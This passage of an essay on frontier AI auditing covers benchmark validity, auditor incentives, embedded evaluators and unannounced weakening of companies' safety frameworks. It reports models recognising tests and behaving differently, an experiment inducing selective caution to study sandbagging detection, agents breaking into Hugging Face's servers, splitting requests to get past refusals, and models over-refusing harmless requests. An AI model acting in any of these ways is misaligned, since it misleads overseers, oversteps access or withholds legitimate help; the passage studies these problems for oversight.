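An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion when an honest developer passes a good test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor correctly examines one part of a company's work but then treats the result as if it covered the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

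The auditor may test the wrong system. A large developer has many models, including research versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The public chatbot may be the best controlled of them. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors tend, often unintentionally, to examine what is easiest to see.

Even when the auditor tests the right system, the developer may change it afterwards. Engineers can connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to another model, all without changing the underlying model. Any of these changes can alter what a malicious user can do. The Palm Beach laboratory took a similar risk when it relied partly on its validation of an older version of its DNA software. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring to remedy this error.

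Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but help with the same project when a user spreads it over several, or when software lets the model carry out a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk from a worrying model low. In either case, testing the model alone gives the wrong answer, much as testing DNA software without its analyst did.

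The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and checks for abuse, but leave its training computers or stored models exposed. A thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

They propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That would cost far more than testing one model, and several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI. Their argument is based on how these companies operate rather than on a count of audits that went wrong. Still, an auditor can cheaply adopt part of the proposal by stating which systems and settings the audit's conclusion covers.

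Testers can also choose the wrong uses to test. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten companies' audits of their own language models. The audits focused on hypothetical users trying to defeat the safeguards and largely left out real uses in fields such as education and public policy. A company that tests only for attackers may never find out that its model treats ordinary students unfairly.

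### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Even with the right system and the right settings, a test has to measure what its name says it measures, which researchers call construct validity. The best-known challenge to AI safety benchmarks on this point is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether models did well on safety tests mainly because they were more capable in general.

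One study combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each model. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, one near zero means they are unrelated, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

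| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
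| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like capability tests too. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these two tests as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A more capable model may well repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users. But the score can't show that the developer did any safety work, and it is little help in assessing dangers that grow with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

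Later studies used more models and found more mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unusable rankings, and grouped the rest by what they were supposed to measure. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly. Tests of refusal or bias often ranked them differently from other tests with the same label, and some pairs gave unrelated or opposite rankings. As in 2024, some groups of safety tests, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability than with each other.

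Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test for social bias, can depend on a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. This finding complicates the 2024 list of exceptions, which included BBQ's ambiguous questions, though the two studies may have scored BBQ differently. It also matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

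Surprisingly, whether two benchmarks both used a language model to grade free-form answers predicted their agreement better than whether they claimed to test the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several properties that have no reason to rise and fall together. Either explanation makes it hard for an auditor to justify reporting one number for bias.

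A single overall safety score is even harder to defend. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors behind the results. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but five of the eight benchmarks test for refusal of harmful requests and only one tests for refusal of harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise its model's simple average across the benchmarks by making it refuse more requests of both kinds.

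Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among tests for agents. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising harmless records, clearing only 4% of them. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a harmful task from failing at it, so the model's good score may partly reflect incompetence. The correlation with capability also depended on how R-Judge was scored. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that a model cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

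Today, the claim that safety benchmarks merely measure capability is true of only some benchmarks and some scores, and nobody can tell which without checking.

### When the check is broken

Checking a benchmark is itself a measurement, and it can go wrong. One common method is to change the test questions in ways that should or shouldn't affect the scores, then see whether the scores change as expected. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, applies this method to five safety benchmarks with two small open models, and records every fault the researchers found in their own procedure.

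One of the benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, presents two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other. The code marked the stereotyped sentence as correct, so a model that preferred the stereotype almost every time scored 0.99, which looks like near-perfect fairness. The researchers also checked whether relabelling the answer options would affect the score. Their program stored the new labels in a place the scoring code didn't read, so every "changed" question on two of the benchmarks was identical to the original. An unchanged score would have looked like evidence that the test was robust. Elsewhere, the program could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong.

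With all of these faults, the final numbers look normal. The researchers introduced one fault while repairing another, and noticed it only when they inspected the detailed output. They want auditors to publish a log of such errors, listing each wrong figure, its correction and how much the result changed. Theirs is a single small case study, with 200 questions per benchmark, so it can't show how common these faults are elsewhere. But few readers of an ordinary audit report could check it for them.

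### Models that recognise tests

Benchmark results are useful only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it does in ordinary use. That assumption has become less secure because models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In the newest measurement of this ability, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were which.

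The main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score overall, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

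These figures are rough, because the choice of questions changed some models' scores by up to 0.08, and the ranking of models could depend on which AI system had produced the real-use records. They also measure only whether models recognise an evaluation when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does address behaviour, and says that models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to test awareness.

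A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing real is at stake. An auditor therefore can't correct for these effects just by assuming that models look safer under test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is alongside its results, so that readers can judge how much weight to give them.

Statistical checks may catch some cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious during a test, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on certain ones. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items and passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of the cases of selective caution, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. Caution on every question leaves no such pattern, so an auditor needs the model's earlier results to spot it. Behaviour that researchers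 request is probably easier to detect than behaviour that arises in training.

### When an imperfect measure beats none

Without tests, though, outsiders would have only the developer's word. New York's hiring audits had gaps, but they revealed some low impact ratios. Desai and colleagues want better benchmarks, and they worry that people will use their findings to argue against safety evaluation.

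*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, pursuing the measure does little harm. For instance, if the goal and the error vary equally and independently, on average half of each extra point reflects a real gain in the goal. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous differences in the goal, the highest scores come mainly from error, and among the top scorers a better score goes with a worse result. Such a measure is a poor way to choose the safest model, even if it still helps identify bad ones.

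The reply also depends on the test not drawing effort away from safety. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would put 5 units of effort into safety work if there were no test. It would then score 5, short of the 12 it needs to pass. If it won't put in more than 5 units, it can pass by putting 3.5 into polishing and 1.5 into safety work, which gives 10.5 + 1.5 = 12 points. Its score more than doubles while its safety work falls by 70%. If it is willing to put in more, it can keep all 5 units of safety work and gain the missing 7 points with about 2.3 units of polishing. That does no harm, but it makes the model no safer. The test makes this developer do more safety work only if polishing takes at least as much effort per point as safety work, or if the expected penalty outweighs the effort saved. The test could still help by revealing a problem the developer didn't know about, which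 the example ignores.

A test's value also depends on how people use a pass. If a buyer stops making its own checks because a model has a certificate, the test should be compared with those checks rather than with no checks. A failure deserves more weight than a pass, because a model that gives dangerous help in a test has shown that it can, while one that gives none may be safe, may have recognised the test or may have been asked the wrong questions. It would make sense to let a failure stop a release, once someone has read the answers and ruled out a scoring error, and to keep looking for risks after a pass.

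## Who pays auditors, gives them access and controls what they publish

A failed test can stop a release only if the auditor reports it. But in most kinds of audit, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the next contract if she is strict. AI companies also decide how much of their work an auditor sees and, to some extent, what she publishes.

### How a client gets a lenient auditor

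Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from a client and expects to keep it for another five years, so she would lose 50 if it left now. She has found a serious fault. If reporting it makes the client 60 percentage points more likely to leave, reporting it would cost her 30 on average. If she passes the client anyway, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out and she is penalised 200, so a false pass would cost her 10 on average, which is 20 less than reporting the fault.

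| | Cost of reporting the fault | Expected cost of a false pass | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | 30 | 10 | A false pass, by 20 |
| Any penalty comes years later, and she counts it at half | 30 | 5 | A false pass, by 25 |
| Someone else assigns the auditor | 0 | 10 | An honest report, by 10 |
| Re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | 30 | 40 | An honest report, by 10 |

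Few auditors reason this coldly, and most would refuse to lie. But the same pressure affects choices that don't require a lie, such as which systems to sample, how long to pursue an odd result and whether to call a fault minor. Clients can also get lenient findings without changing how any auditor behaves. If some auditors are stricter by temperament, clients will gradually move to the more lenient ones, leaving the strict ones short of work.

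Credit ratings before 2008 are the usual precedent. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If someone at the agency doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the safest rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor, according to the policy analyst Keller Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The agencies had government certification, but any penalty was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once. The agencies' statistical models also underestimated how many borrowers could default together, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from who paid.

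### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much clearer evidence. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year, and each factory picked its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator, which could order the factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off.

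The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. The others were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing their own. A central pool paid these auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated some of the readings at a random sample of the plants, and the auditors knew in advance that they would. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks also earned more.

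Under the ordinary system, the readings auditors reported clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in the smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

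By the end of the experiment, emissions at the plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the rest, or about a fifth of the typical distance between a plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was also most likely to punish. Few studies of audits can examine both the reports and the outcomes that the audits are meant to improve. The Ontario surgery study measured what happened to patients but couldn't check whether the hospitals' reports were true, and the studies of New York's hiring audits examined the reports without being able to see what happened to applicants.

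The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have had little effect without the re-checks, or the re-checks might have been enough on their own.

For AI, the result suggests that better standards and training won't fix an audit if the auditor gains by overlooking problems. The experiment's re-checks are harder to transfer. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent, honest teams may disagree about whether a language model would deceive its developer. Re-checks would work better on narrower claims, such as that a company ran the tests it reports and that repeating them gives the same scores.

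Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors, but few groups can examine a frontier AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

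Finally, plants in Gujarat had a regulator to fear. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the AI governance researcher Bogen says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She thinks testers also need, among other things, agreed ways of measuring, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a rule that companies must fix the problems they find.

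### What the AI companies have agreed to

Frontier AI companies choose their own auditors and negotiate a separate contract with each. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the public rarely saw the terms, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used confidential information.

A good assessment at the time still depended largely on documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

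The companies promised outside assessors much more access after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

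In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters also reported that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

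The table compares three of these arrangements. The information on Anthropic comes from NDTV. The information on OpenAI comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

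| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and transcripts from earlier training and testing |
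| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about it | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

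METR's arrangement is the most generous that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR also works at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

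None of OpenAI's arrangements clearly amounts to the access that Altman promised, and Transluce says its own arrangement does not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It has also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September whose terms are less demanding than Altman's pledge.

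### Access as a form of payment

Fees are a smaller problem in AI auditing than they were in Gujarat. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need any one company's fee.

But an evaluator still needs the company to give it access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. A harsh report could put that assessment at risk, much as a harsh audit puts an auditor's fee for the next year at risk.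 There is no sign that Transluce will soften its report, and its promise to list every refused request makes it harder for OpenAI to obstruct the work unnoticed. Even so, Transluce depends on the company it is evaluating for the next assessment, and the Gujarat reform was designed to keep auditors out of that position.

The rules on redaction have a similar limit. OpenAI agreed that it would not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and Amodei made the same commitment for Anthropic. An evaluator can also say that a redaction weakened its report, but readers still can't tell how much the missing material matters. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". OpenAI's safety and security committee, part of the board of its affiliated foundation, will receive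 Transluce's findings in full. The directors can then check the managers, but the public has to trust the directors' judgement.

Employees' statements are even harder to publish, because Apollo may report them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an engineer who is worried about her own managers probably won't come forward if they will hear about it first. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

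Closer contact can make auditors less independent. Chiodo says auditors need people more than documents, because an auditor with a million documents can't get anything done. But he warns that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cooling-off periods, during which evaluators may not take jobs at the company and company staff may not join the evaluator, remove part of the temptation to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols include them. They don't prevent friendships, though, and rotating staff regularly might do more.

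### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over access to staff intensified around the beginning of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

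The three published their account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reprinted by The Indian Express (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she once had access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to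 remove it.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not describe the further breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, encouraged critical debate and remained committed to outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

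An outsider can't settle this from the public statements. A company that lets evaluators in needs to control confidential material, and it may have good legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. But the same silence would suit a company that wanted to get rid of critics. The researchers said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an employee who doesn't know what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less than they permit. Written rules about what staff may discuss would help both sides. Legal protection for employees who report dangers is a separate remedy.

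The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four assessors in November. Korbak nevertheless wrote that the arrangement showed Altman's pledge was an "awkward overpromise", and that auditors need employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week as the November announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cited 80 incidents and accused the company of putting growth above safety. The lawsuit may let a court examine internal records that no evaluator could publish.

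### Which incentive each remedy changes

The main proposals would change how auditors are paid, how likely they are to be caught doing a poor audit, or how freely a company can refuse an auditor.

| Remedy | Incentive it would change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A strict auditor keeps her income | The company's control over access |
| Assurance levels | A shallow audit carries a label that buyers and insurers can discount | The client's choice of auditor |
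| A body that audits auditors | A lenient auditor risks losing her accreditation | The client's choice among accredited auditors |
| Licensed private verifiers | A verifier that fails to ensure the government's safety outcomes can lose its licence | The client's choice among licensed verifiers |
| Compulsory embedding | A developer can't refuse evaluators altogether | Access and publication, unless the law sets them |
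| The White House accord | A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment | Nearly everything else |

To avoid repeating the mistakes of bond rating, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would then pay the evaluators. The idea, which Anthropic has endorsed, comes closest to Gujarat's central pool. It would do little for evaluators who already refuse fees, but it might let commercial auditors, which can't live on donations, be strict without risking their income. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have also urged companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. A company would then find it harder to drop one strict group unnoticed, and the groups could check one another's findings.

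Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state how far a reader can rely on them, and define four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels aren't yet feasible. Such a scale could keep readers from treating "embedded" as a seal of quality in itself, since an assessor who works on site but meets only company-approved employees still depends a good deal on the company's word.

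They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit with power to revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, had earlier called for a permanent board to keep audit methods current, because they expected any fixed standard to go out of date within a year or so. Both proposals leave the choice of auditor to the company, so much of their effect would depend on how often the new body repeated an auditor's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

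In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed giving private firms a larger role. The government would state the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to buy the services of one. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes a voluntary version in which developers that obtain a certificate from an "independent verification organisation" would get partial protection from liability.

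Scholl thinks these verifiers would repeat the history of the rating agencies. Once a verifier meets the government's minimum, being any stricter would lose it clients, so it will compete on speed and price. He criticizes Fathom's version more strongly because it omits the penalties that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose. A Fathom verifier could punish a developer only by withdrawing the certificate and losing the income from it.

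The proposers rely on the licence to prevent this. A verifier that lets standards slip will miss the government's targets and lose its licence, so verifiers should compete to meet the targets better and more cheaply. This could work for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud or bad medical advice from a chatbot. It is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before one happened. Governments may also hesitate to revoke licences. Scholl points out that they have deliberately kept large accounting firms in business to avoid concentrating the market further, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. A government would probably be at least as reluctant to act if there were only a few competent AI verifiers.

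Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for verifiers, but Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. The second year in Gujarat suggests a way to keep competition. If a regulator assigned the work and paid more to verifiers whose findings held up when re-checked, they would compete on accuracy. Nobody has tried this in AI, and it would work only for findings that a second team can reproduce.

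Legislators have so far left most of these choices open. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require embedded evaluators, and OpenAI supports it.

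Bauer-Kahan expects strong legal requirements to stop companies from staging tests to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. His warning applies mainly to laws that prescribe the content of an audit, as New York's hiring law does. A law could instead specify who selects the auditor, which records and staff the auditor can access, and who decides on redactions, and let the auditor choose the tests. A company could still cooperate grudgingly under such a law, but it couldn't replace an auditor for being strict.

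## How AI companies' safety frameworks change, and whether practice follows them

Even an auditor the company can't dismiss needs a standard to check it against. At the largest AI developers, that standard is often the company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. An auditor who reads only the current version will miss any promise the company dropped in the last revision.

### If-then commitments

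Safety frameworks rely heavily on promises that a company will put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) explained this design when it announced the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

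In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

This is the kind of advance commitment that the DNA laboratories failed to make. But it works only if testers can tell when a model has met the condition and the company can withstand the consequences of doing what it promised, and Anthropic came to doubt both.

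### How the frameworks acquired legal force

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made them a legal requirement for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

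SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, but leaves most of the content to the developer. For instance, a company must explain how it sets its danger thresholds, but can set them where it likes. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because strict, specific ones give the Attorney General more to enforce.

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The Code asks for more in a company's safety framework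 than SB 53 does, including criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards for each tier of risk, and estimates of when the company's models will reach the next tier.

Both regimes also regulate revisions:

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think that its framework, or its adherence to it, is seriously inadequate |
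| Content of the review | Left to the company | Whether the framework suits the risks, any departures from it and the reasons for them |
| Explanation of changes | A justification for any "material modification" | A changelog that describes how and why the framework changed |
| Recipient and deadline | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". Neither regime explicitly requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, so a company can explain why it revised its framework but leave readers to find the changes themselves.

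### Counting unannounced changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens. Zhu collected 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, nine related documents, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Zhu could not find three other versions known to exist. Seven companies had published more than one labelled version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of these pairs for the main analysis.

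Zhu defined a commitment as a statement that the company does, will or may do something. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the later one, or moved it to another document. Zhu put new commitments in a separate category. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength was not.

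Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Zhu classed a change as announced if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, partially announced if the account pointed to the right area without giving the direction or substance, and silent if the account didn't identify the change at all. Microsoft partially announced one change. It used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't reveal that the discussions will be less frequent.

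If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Zhu counted 42 material changes between the first and second versions of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and not announced 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24% (10 of 42).

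Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and the accounts omitted 64% of them by a strict standard for what counts as a mention, or 30% by a lenient one. For example, OpenAI had promised to continue to enable "external research and government access", but the second version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the account didn't mention the change. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

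Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When the 173 new commitments are also counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a company can add several minor commitments and drop a major one.

Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about weakenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than accidental omission, but does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener to describe what is new.

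### How reliable the rates are

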